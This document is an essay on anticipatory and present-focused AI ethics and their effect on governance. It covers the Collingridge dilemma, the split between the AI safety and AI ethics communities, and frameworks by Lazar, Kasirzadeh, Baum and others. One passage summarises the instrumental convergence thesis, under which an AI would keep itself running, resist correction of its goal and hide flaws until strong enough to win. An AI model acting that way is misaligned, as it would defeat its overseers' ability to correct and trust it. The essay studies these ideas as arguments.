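# Anticipatory and Present-Focused AI Ethics and Their Influence on Governance

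## Where the two approaches came from

AI ethics is the study of how artificial intelligence affects people and what developers, users and governments should do about it. Researchers take two approaches. In the anticipatory approach, they try to identify problems that a technology may cause before those problems occur, while there is still time to shape the technology or its rules. In the present-focused approach, they start from harms that systems in use already cause, such as a wrongful arrest based on a face-recognition error, and then seek a remedy, someone to hold accountable, or a ban.

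The two approaches only loosely match the two camps that public arguments about AI usually assign them to. The AI ethics community mainly studies fairness and accountability, while the AI safety community studies catastrophic risk and alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people actually want. Ethicists were trying to address problems with new technologies before they arose well before an AI safety community existed, and some of the early research on biased algorithms was anticipatory too.

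### Technology ethics around 2005

In the early 2000s the ethics of technology was hardly a field. Bioethicists wrote about medical technology, environmental ethicists about pollution and neuroethicists about brain science. Computer ethicists had their own journals and conferences. The philosopher Philip Brey, who worked on these questions throughout the period, describes the subject then as fragmented, reactive and academic. Computer ethicists wrote about hacking, online privacy and the digital divide, all problems with machines that people already owned. They mostly used the same method that other ethicists applied to euthanasia or cloning. They defined the disputed practice, established the facts and the concepts, and then applied ethical principles. Policymakers took little notice of this work, and few ethicists tried to get their attention.

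Computer ethics did contain one forward-looking idea. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, argued that computers create "policy vacuums", situations for which people have no rule because the old concepts do not fit. He used the computer program as an example. Copyright traditionally protects a program if it is the expression of an idea, while patent law protects it if it is a process. Nobody can write a sensible policy for protecting programs until someone settles what a program is.

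Twenty years later, Moor wanted ethicists to get involved earlier. In *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Moor, 2009, a reprint of a 2005 paper), he started from the premise that technological outcomes are not inevitable and that people can choose, at least collectively, which technologies to have and how to use them. Besides computing, he had in mind genetic technology, neurotechnology and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). He expected them to reinforce one another, and he thought "ethics as usual" would be inadequate. He offered an agenda more than a method, proposing that ethicists assess a technology repeatedly before, during and after its development, work with scientists, engineers and social scientists to learn what it can do, and produce analyses that guide actual decisions, which the standard ethical theories often fail to do.

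David Sanford Horner expressed "radical scepticism" about the claim that forecasters could fill policy vacuums by anticipating them. Horner argued that people know too little about the future and that what they do know misleads them, because a prediction can change the events it describes, and technologies develop in jumps and backfire on their users.

The field nonetheless became more proactive, as Moor had urged. Brey (2012) agreed with Moor that far too little work had gone into proactive methods, and proposed one, "anticipatory technology ethics". Other researchers proposed more. By 2025 most research in technology ethics dealt with emerging technologies, and companies, governments and international organizations had hired ethicists. Brey concludes that the field met Moor's challenge, although Brey designed several of the methods and so is not a neutral judge. Funding also explains part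 of the change, since most funders now want research to contribute to policy. Nanotechnology and neurotechnology, both on Moor's list, brought less change than people expected, while the biggest changes for most people came from social media, smartphones and AI, all products of the computing revolution that Moor regarded as already under way.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Calls to act early usually rest on an argument that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. The argument, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are known. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 there were so few cars that a government could easily have changed how people built and used them, but nobody could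 have predicted the air pollution they would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, industries and daily life depended on the car, and changing it had become slow and expensive.

The pacing problem is the related complaint that laws and institutions change more slowly than the technology they govern, and may do so even when everyone understands the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on environmental and safety risks, points out that societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, although the chemistry of exhaust was understood. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection on the pacing problem by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), includes an example of a law that could become outdated under its own terms. The US Congress tied polluted areas' legal duties to a particular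 standard for ozone, a main ingredient of smog, but the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating that standard. Any update would make the old duties absurd to enforce. In his own chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant distinguished problems that fall under obsolete rules from problems that have no meaningful oversight. He also collected evidence that legislatures, agencies and courts had themselves become slower over recent decades.

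Experience refutes the starkest form of the dilemma, which would make control of technology impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes three types of risk that societies have managed comparatively well. In the first, a new machine does harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, so regulators do not have to wait for surprises. In the second, engineers can build precaution into a system, as they have in civil aviation, where fatal accidents have declined for decades even though nobody can calculate every way an aircraft might fail. The third covers risks that come from scientific research itself and not from the technology deployed later. AI fits rather well into two of the categories that the article lists as still hard to manage: risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and risks from capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined.

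Scholars also disagree about how to respond to the dilemma. Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, treats it as a restatement of the pacing problem that has early control of new technologies built in as the answer. Anticipatory governance means building the institutional capacity to foresee and manage a technology's effects while intervention is still possible. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, suspects that the term is a more polite name for the precautionary principle, which Thierer defines as holding back an innovation until its developers prove it harmless. This reading of Collingridge is doubtful. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, returned to the original work and found remedies that depend much less on prediction, such as keeping several technical options open, preferring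 designs that tolerate mistakes, and making decisions that people can later correct. Thierer is more convincing in complaining that scholars who call for early governance rarely supply a blueprint.

The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson objects to the idea of a pacing problem. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that law should not try to keep up with technology at all, because old and general rules about fraud, injury and contract already cover new machines, and courts can adapt them case by case. Hurried statutes tend to protect large companies. Dickinson's recent example is a Mississippi law requiring social-media platforms to verify users' ages, after which the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state. The argument is a fair warning about badly timed statutes, but it helps less where a harm is irreversible or where the victims cannot trace it to anyone they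 could sue.

### Looking ahead without superintelligence

Technology ethics acquired its forward-looking habits from work on other technologies, not from concern about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which many people now associate with worry about future AI. In the 1960s American analysts practiced "technology assessment", studying the likely consequences of projects such as supersonic air travel. Jack Stilgoe and David Guston trace the ideas behind "responsible innovation" to the same decade, when *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, and the Vietnam War prompted scientists to question their social responsibility. In the late 1980s the Human Genome Project led to research programs on the ethical, legal and social implications of science, known as ELSI, and in the 2000s the US government funded similar work on nanotechnology.

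The vocabulary also came from this tradition. Marchant's 2011 collection contains a chapter on anticipatory ethics by Deborah Johnson, a computer ethicist, and another on anticipatory governance by Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy. Johnson wrote about who is accountable for software agents, a more modest topic than existential risk.

Even the objections predate the current debate about AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls that critics of nanotechnology ethics in the 2000s accused ethicists of amplifying hype and neglecting current dangers in favor of hypothetical ones. Critics of AI safety later made both accusations in almost the same words.

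The traditions had occasional contact. Moor's short bibliography lists "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 article in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might endanger the human species. But Moor's case for proactive ethics does not depend on Joy's conclusion, and would hold even for a technology whose worst possible harm was invading privacy.

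### From superintelligence to the AI safety community

The AI safety community grew from a narrower and more alarming idea, and at first it developed mostly outside technology ethics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build superintelligent AI. He soon decided that such a machine would be dangerous by default and began working on how to make one safe. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

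Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, supplied much of the academic framework. In 2002 he published a paper on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Others set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in the United States in 2014. These institutes treated AI as one of several risks, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did a great deal to make AI their top concern.

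The argument rests mainly on two theses, which Häggström (2024) summarizes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so greater intelligence will not by itself make a machine benevolent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a sufficiently intelligent AI will adopt certain intermediate goals almost whatever its final goal is. It will try to keep itself running, acquire resources and protect its final goal from change, because all of these help it achieve that goal. Together, the theses imply that a superintelligent AI with a badly chosen goal would resist correction and might hide the problem until it was strong enough to win.

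If that is right, developers cannot learn from the accident and fix the next version. This is the Collingridge dilemma in its harshest form, because late control of such a machine might be impossible rather than just expensive, as it was with the car. Lazar calls the theory of existential risk from AI a canonical form of anticipatory ethics, but faults much of it for determinism, because some of its proponents infer the outcome from the machine alone and ignore the society around it. Concern about superintelligence is one kind of anticipatory work, and many people who do anticipatory work do not share it.

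During the 2010s some mainstream computer scientists began to take the idea seriously. In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which treated the worry as a set of ordinary engineering questions, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when its instructions don't mention vases. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the case for a general audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). The danger still looked distant. In 2020 the analyst Ajeya Cotra produced what Häggström considers the most ambitious forecast of the time, with a median date for transformative AI about three decades away.

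### From computer ethics to FAccT and AIES

Meanwhile computer ethicists had begun to examine how software treats different people. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems", whose examples included airline reservation systems that favored certain carriers' flights in their listings. The subject grew quickly once companies and public agencies used machine learning to make decisions about people. Machine learning programs derive their rules from past data, which contain past discrimination. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that Google searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Three years later journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, it had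 labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants.

A series of workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning began in 2014 and led to a full conference, now called FAccT, which first met in New York in February 2018. There, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented evidence that commercial programs for classifying gender from photographs made far more errors with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The same month, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the Association for Computing Machinery held the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. Its program was broader than FAccT's and included a paper on the dangers of an international AI race by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both worked at Cambridge institutes with an interest in long-term risk.

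Much of the early research on algorithmic bias was present-focused. Sweeney and ProPublica, for example, studied systems that were already affecting people. Lazar also counts this early research as a success for anticipation. Researchers showed that careless use of machine learning would predictably discriminate, they offered ways to reduce the bias, and in Lazar's view the damage turned out smaller than readers of their work might have feared. Lazar doesn't measure how much harm would have occurred without the warnings, so the size of the success is a guess. But the description of the method is sound, because a researcher who audits one deployed program to keep others off the market is doing both present-focused and anticipatory work.

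### ChatGPT and the public dispute

By 2022 the two communities had separate conferences and reading lists, but most outsiders could not have told them apart. In a talk that November, Scott Aaronson, a leading quantum computing researcher who had just taken leave to work on safety at OpenAI, said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film.

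A couple of weeks later, on November 30, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI (models that produce text, images, sound or code) became a common topic of conversation, and the dispute became public too. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. Within days Gebru and three researchers who had written an earlier paper with her on the dangers of large language models replied that the letter focused on imagined risks and ignored the exploitation and bias that AI companies were already causing. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In response, an editorial in *Nature* called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Meredith Whittaker, a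 prominent critic of the technology industry, called existential risk from AI a ghost story. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern machine learning, said that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention but that the prospect of machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence was the more serious threat.

Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Häggström openly sympathizes with the safety side and bases this finding on a reading of the literature, not a systematic count. A simpler explanation for the imbalance is that the safety community was the one getting the headlines in the spring of 2023.

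## What separates anticipatory from present-focused work

Anticipatory work tries to prevent harms that have not happened yet, while present-focused work responds to harms that have already happened. This difference in timing is narrower than the one in the public dispute of 2023, which appeared to divide people worried about today's AI from people worried about future AI.

Neither definition depends on how advanced the AI is, how many people it might hurt or how far off the harm is. An engineer who tests a hiring program for bias the week before its launch is doing anticipatory work, even though the program is ordinary and the harm might be days away. The definitions also apply to work, not people, so the same lawyer can do both kinds by suing over a wrongful arrest and then helping draft rules for a kind of camera that no police force has bought yet.

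The boundary is blurry. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), Lazar defines anticipatory ethics in much the same way, but credits early researchers on bias with intervening "ex ante (or at least early)". Lazar needs that qualification because harms rarely begin on a single date. A program may already be hurting people in one city while other cities are still deciding whether to buy it.

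### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor names

Researchers have often used "near-term" and "long-term" for roughly this division. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that people using these terms mixed together several different distinctions. One of their examples is Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy, which defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only once AI is much more advanced, or arise to a much greater extent then. A problem that exists now and would get much worse with more advanced AI fits both definitions, because the first depends on the date and the second on the technology.

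Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, each of them a matter of degree:

- Capabilities: whether researchers study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether they study the immediate effects of AI on society or possible effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether they study issues that are relatively certain and well understood or ones that are more speculative.
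- Extremity: whether they study effects of every size or give priority to those that may be especially large.

Capabilities and impacts concern time, while certainty and extremity are closer to motives for choosing a topic. These two motives conflict because the worst outcomes tend to be the most speculative. The AI researcher Andrew Ng appealed to certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Extremity mattered more to the funder Open Philanthropy, which said that, all else equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict causes much of the split between the two camps. Values also influence the choice of topic. For example, someone who thinks we owe most to the worst off will probably work on social justice whatever they believe about superintelligence.

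The old labels also led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument did not assume superintelligence was close. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

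This division also leaves no obvious place for research on the lasting effects of existing systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether discrimination by current algorithms could entrench inequality, and how products that rely on large amounts of data are changing what people expect to keep private. They place their own research in this area, so they have some interest in calling it neglected. "Lasting" can also mean very different lengths of time. A biased lending program could plausibly affect families for decades, but it is much harder to see how it would matter in a thousand years, the scale that some people who worry about extinction have in mind.

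The labels have also become less accurate since 2020. Häggström points out that forecasts of the critical breakthrough in AI have shrunk from decades to, often, less than ten years, and proposes that we stop using "long-term" to describe something that many leading experts think may happen this decade.

### Five hard cases

The four dimensions describe a topic better than the old labels do, but they don't settle which approach a piece of work takes. Five cases show this, though some of their placements are debatable. The last case, accumulative existential risk, comes from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), in which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed that ordinary harms from AI might add up to a catastrophe.

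| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias research before wide deployment | Current | Soon after deployment | Fairly high | Moderate | Anticipatory; both, if the system is already in use somewhere |
| Autonomous weapons | Current and more advanced | Immediate and later | Mixed | From single deaths to wars | Anticipatory for a ban in advance; present-focused for attacks that have happened |
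| Companion chatbots used by minors | Current | Immediate, and over years | Low for the slow effects | Grave for some children; overall scale unclear | Both |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Current and more advanced | Immediate and later | High for small attacks, low for huge ones | From fraud to failed power grids | Both |
| Accumulative existential risk | Mostly current and near-future | Over decades | Low | Maximal | Anticipatory, with present harms as evidence |

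Only bias research is at all easy to classify as anticipatory or present-focused. Autonomous weapons are harder to classify by topic alone. Prunkl and Whittlestone list them among the standard examples of a near-term issue, but the papers they cite for this, from 2012 and 2013, are about whether states should ban such weapons, which is a question about prevention. Autonomous warfare is also on a well-known list of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025).

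AI-assisted cyberattacks also fall under both kinds of work. Kasirzadeh counts them among AI's "social" risks, alongside misinformation and discrimination, while Hendrycks and colleagues count cyberterrorism among the catastrophic risks. Tracing last month's break-in is present-focused work, and testing whether an unreleased model can attack a power grid is anticipatory, though both may involve the same hacking technique.

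Some of the harm from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, may be slow. A family that sues over a child's death can show a present harm, but nobody can yet show the effects of growing up with such a chatbot from early childhood to adulthood. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, describes harms of this kind, which build up through repeated everyday use without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. By the time there is enough evidence for a present-focused case, much of the damage may be done. But a researcher who steps in earlier has to rely on a forecast, even though the product has been on the market for years.

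So the simple division fails when people use it to sort topics. It works tolerably well for a particular lawsuit, audit or forecast.

### How ordinary harms could add up to catastrophe

Accumulative existential risk is harder to fit into the division, because it makes present harms part of a forecast about the end of civilization. Most writing on existential risk imagines a sudden catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord says that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh calls this view the decisive hypothesis. The usual example is Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up everything on Earth, including people. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares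 these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

In this mechanism, many different AI systems first cause local trouble in the economy, politics and the military. The trouble spreads along particular connections, much as one trading error can set off automated reactions at other firms. Disruptions from different sources then make one another worse, and each leaves society less able to absorb the next until, past some threshold, it can no longer absorb even a modest shock.

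Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake video and text have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

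Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That is a good reason to think a collapse could reach everywhere, but a weak reason to think people could never rebuild, and the collapse would be existential only if it were permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring, but leaves open how to identify the critical thresholds and proposes computer simulations as future work. For now the hypothesis rests on a carefully constructed story, as does the paperclip machine, though Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative model gives a more realistic picture of the risks.

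Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes what is probably the most damaging criticism. Jedlička argues that in Kasirzadeh's account, feedback only makes matters worse and society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real people form movements and trends reverse. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but when citizens in the account resist surveillance, the only result is more surveillance.

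Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks already included a slow erosion of human potential or values, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a related path, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. This could happen without a blackout or any other trigger.

One of the cases Kasirzadeh cites is the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece. If Kasirzadeh is right, a journalist who documents the hacking is recording both a present harm and an early stage of a possible catastrophe. On this view, though, almost any harm could qualify as existential. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks do, but without a threshold it is hard to tell which ones do.

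### Baum's alternative division

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute thought people were drawing the line in the wrong place. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) begins with two familiar camps, which it calls presentists and futurists. Presentists want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and futurists want it to go to AI that might one day transform the world. Each camp contains two different sorts of people. Some futurists want to build a machine with general intelligence because that is the grand ambition of their field. Others start from ethics. They count future lives equally with present ones, and because there could be vastly more future lives, they conclude that today's problems are small by comparison. Baum notes the irony that these futurists pay little attention to racial bias because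 of a principle of equality, which is the usual ground for opposing it. The presentists include critics of biased software, but also many engineers who regard social effects as somebody else's job.

Baum therefore proposed two other factions: "intellectualists", who think researchers should develop AI for its intellectual merit, and "societalists", who think they should develop it for its impacts on society. The critic of biased software and the philosopher worried about extinction are both societalists, and will disagree about priorities as people in politics normally do. Baum also expected the boundary between near-term and long-term AI to shift, since what is long-term now may one day be near-term.

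This division doesn't help much in sorting research on harm, because all five hard cases fall on the societalist side. It is more useful as a reminder that the anticipatory and present-focused approaches have a good deal in common, since both are concerned with AI's consequences. Baum's description of the opposing faction also looks a little dated. In 2018 the typical AI researcher may well have been a scientist who cared mostly about the science. But a company that builds AI to make money fits neither faction well, and one that says it is building AI for the good of humanity sounds societalist regardless of what its products do.

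### Does "AI safety" mean more than preventing harm?

If both approaches try to protect people from AI, it is odd that only some of the work is called safety. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine three possible meanings of "AI safety". On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, the field is a branch of safety engineering and must use that discipline's methods.

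They find that many researchers define their field using something like the Safety Conception but act on a narrower one. Other evidence supports this finding. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of the two literatures. Bias, fairness, labor conditions and the environment were prominent in AI ethics papers, while words for catastrophic risk appeared only in AI safety papers, along with many technical terms for faults and attacks. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They found that 78% of ethics papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of safety papers. But they had told the model to count research on harms to people and groups as ethics, and research on highly capable systems as safety, so the definitions produce some of the gap.

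Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the broad meaning is better, partly because it explains what the field's central projects have in common. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it applies to both small and large harms. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. They also make a practical argument that if the field automatically favors catastrophic risks, it will pass over some projects that would prevent more harm, and policymakers will hear from fewer of the relevant experts.

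A broader field might neglect catastrophic risk. Its proponents reply that work on such risk would still come first wherever it does more to reduce harm, and would lose only its automatic priority. This is partly fair, but they are comparing the narrower fields with an ideal broad field that ranks every project by merit. Real funders have to guess at merit, and a specialized field may develop skills that a general one would not.

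*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) narrows the term differently. It defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, which would leave a deliberate cyberattack to the separate field of security. It also acknowledges that the International AI Safety Report and other influential documents use "safety" for the full range of risks. So the term has no settled meaning, and a law or institute with "AI safety" in its name may or may not deal with discrimination.

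Even the Safety Conception leaves out much of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about who may legitimately hold power, explanations that people deserve for their own sake, and justice for people AI has already harmed. Justice for past harms is a large part of the present-focused approach. For example, if police arrest a man because of a face-recognition error, he has a claim to compensation whether or not paying him prevents similar arrests.

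## The argument for acting before harms appear

Compensation does something for a man whom police arrested by mistake. It does much less about a harm that affects a whole society or that nobody can undo. The case for anticipatory work is mainly about harms of that kind, and it has four premises:

1. Some harms are hard to reverse once a technology is entrenched, meaning that people and institutions have come to depend on it.
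2. People can know the outlines of some of these harms early.
3. People have means of influencing the outcome while the technology is still developing.
4. Early work costs less than the harm it averts.

If all four premises are true of a particular harm, it makes sense to work on it before it appears. The premise about entrenchment is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, and the premise about early knowledge is that the other half doesn't always hold. The argument doesn't require detailed predictions or the belief that most new technologies are dangerous. But requiring all four premises to be true of the same harm is stricter than it looks, because the harms people foresee most clearly can often be fixed later, and irreversible harms tend to be speculative.

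### The case before generative AI

Before generative AI, writers on emerging technologies usually defended one or two of these premises at a time. Bostrom wrote about the stakes, and *Technological revolutions* (2007) ranked such revolutions among the most important things that happen to humanity. A shorter version, *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), gives examples. When people took up farming about eleven thousand years ago, the population exploded while nutrition and quality of life declined, at least at first. The printing press helped to bring about mass literacy and the scientific revolution, and centuries later an improved press mass-produced *Mein Kampf*. Effects like these can last for hundreds or thousands of years, yet moral philosophers had written far more about abortion and euthanasia than about technological revolutions.

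Bostrom was much less confident that anyone could foresee or steer such effects. He suggested imagining how today's methods of impact assessment would have performed just before an earlier revolution, and thought the exercise might make ethicists more modest. It is hard to imagine, for example, how those methods could have helped when people in Mesopotamia began farming wheat.

Deborah Johnson was more optimistic about influencing design. In *Software Agents, Anticipatory Ethics, and Accountability*, Johnson (2011) argued that money, law and even vocabulary affect a technology while engineers are still working on it. She therefore rejected the older view that engineers deliver a finished technology and society then decides whether to use it, which leaves ethicists to react. Her example was the software agent, a program that acts without step-by-step instructions from a person. If developers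 call such programs "autonomous", people may conclude that no human is responsible when one causes harm such as a major power failure. Developers who thought early about how courts would assign liability might design the programs differently. Johnson added that such thinking could influence a design even if the legal forecast proved wrong. That is true, but a wrong forecast can also make a design worse, so influence alone does not guarantee improvement.

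It is hard to know enough about a technology early on. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, treated this as the central problem of the field and described two ways around it. In the generic approach, ethicists consider only features that will be present in all or most uses of a technology. For example, scientists knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, however engineers chose to develop it. In the forecasting approach, ethicists make or borrow predictions about particular devices and how people will use them. Brey preferred forecasting to the extent that it can be reliable, because it uncovers many more issues. But the generic approach better supports the premise about early knowledge, which requires knowing only the outlines of a technology.

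By 2020 technology companies were reviewing the ethics of their own products. In *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, Floridi and Strait (2020) surveyed the methods available to these companies and described how a review can lead them to change a feature, redesign their research or cancel a project. The premise that acting early costs less is most plausible here, because changing a feature before launch is usually cheap. But uncertainty is especially high during research and development, when nobody has settled what the product will do. Floridi and Strait also found that successful methods forecast small, local moral changes more reliably than changes in institutions or abstract principles. They regarded foresight as only one tool in an ethical review.

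### Lazar's four conditions and the technological horizon

Lazar's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute restates the argument for current AI. Lazar thinks anticipatory ethics is especially appropriate when four conditions hold:

- Technical progress is rapid.
- The gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be small.
- The possible outcomes range widely, from very good to very bad.
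- People have levers with which to influence those outcomes in advance.

As evidence of rapid progress, Lazar cites reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Earlier language models spent the same amount of computation on every word and were poor at abandoning a bad line of thought. These weaknesses gave some reason to think there was a limit to how good the models could get. Reasoning models can spend more effort on harder problems and can backtrack. Lazar inferred only that two obstacles in principle had become much smaller, not that progress would be unlimited. Nothing since has made this condition look doubtful.

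The evidence that the gap between research and widespread use is small comes mostly from the internet industry. PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine, took around five years to get from doctoral research to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, research on predicting what people would click on could go from a conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. AI companies can now reach even more people with a software update, and start-ups have built products that current models aren't yet good enough to run.

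Lazar's examples of possible outcomes include economic growth ten times faster than today's and a lasting advantage for attackers over defenders of computer networks. The point about levers relies on a comparison with medicine. An ethicist can advise on whether to permit a new treatment but cannot adjust its side effects to suit human values, whereas developers can adjust an AI system's behavior. What they adjust depends on which effects they expect. Lazar also wants ethicists to propose good uses for AI, and complains that academic reviewers accept speculation about a technology's dangers more readily than speculation about its benefits.

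Unlike the four premises, these conditions don't include irreversibility. They depend instead on speed, because a harm could become widespread before anyone has developed a remedy. This is easier to defend than a claim about entrenchment, since it also covers harms that people could eventually undo. But the conditions don't ensure that people can foresee the outcomes, and a wide range of possible outcomes makes foresight harder.

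To fill this gap, Lazar introduces the technological horizon, the boundary of the possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and society. An ethicist who stays within it considers only plausible extensions of existing systems and holds the surrounding society relatively fixed. Without the limit on technology, few rules constrain speculation, and the only way to intervene is to stop all AI research. An ethicist who didn't hold society relatively fixed would have to predict a new society as well as its technology.

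Within the horizon, Lazar asks what hazards and opportunities would follow if AI systems acquired a certain capability and institutions were roughly as they are now. The answer is a list of features that make particular outcomes more or less likely, rather than a prediction of how everything will turn out. Lazar applies this method to AI agents, whose capabilities might stall, match those of a competent computer user or go far beyond them. An ethicist can study all three possibilities without deciding which is most likely.

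It is less clear whether the horizon includes "transformative AI", which Lazar defines as AI that rapidly changes more or less every sector of society and has capabilities that are hard to predict in detail. Lazar suspects that it does, because there is a real chance of such AI within a decade, its architecture would probably resemble that of current systems, and the companies now in the lead would probably build it. Lazar also argues that the world is stable enough, in broad outline, to support sensible projections. This is the weakest step, because a technology that changes every sector would also change the society that the method holds fixed. Lazar recognizes the difficulty and says that ethicists would then have to trace how one kind of society turns into another, which is much closer to ordinary futurology than to the cautious method Lazar started with. Still, the likely continuity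 in architecture and companies is a decent reason to think that some early work would remain useful.

### Can anyone foresee the harm?

The most direct attack on the premise about early knowledge came from the debate about nanotechnology. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticized ethicists who were discussing whether technology might one day give people vastly greater mental powers, or even immortality. Their arguments began with an "if", a merely possible development, and continued with a "then", a consequence that demanded attention now, as though the development were no longer hypothetical. In the clearest example, Nordmann accepts that if scientists could ever stop people from aging, society would face the question of whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann objects when this claim becomes an accusation that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder,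 however small its chance of success.

People can also lose sight of an "if" when they extrapolate from a trend. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, which let paralyzed patients spell out words by concentrating. The communication rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later. According to the minutes, patients might communicate about as fast as people speak by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. The minutes contained no argument that it would.

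Nordmann accepts some kinds of thinking about the future, and gives global warming as an example of how to do it properly. People first established that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthroughs, and then looked for ways to slow it rather than calling for an ethics of life under water. By contrast, Nordmann accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had argued that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann thought this meant taking a possibility seriously just because nobody could rule it out.

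Forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI have since shortened so much that an ethicist who began preparing in 2007 would not have wasted the time, which favors Bostrom on that example. This doesn't make the inference sound, since the same reasoning would also have justified preparing for immortality and for the global abundance that some people expected from nanotechnology. Nordmann's standard would have excluded those topics, but it would also have excluded advanced AI.

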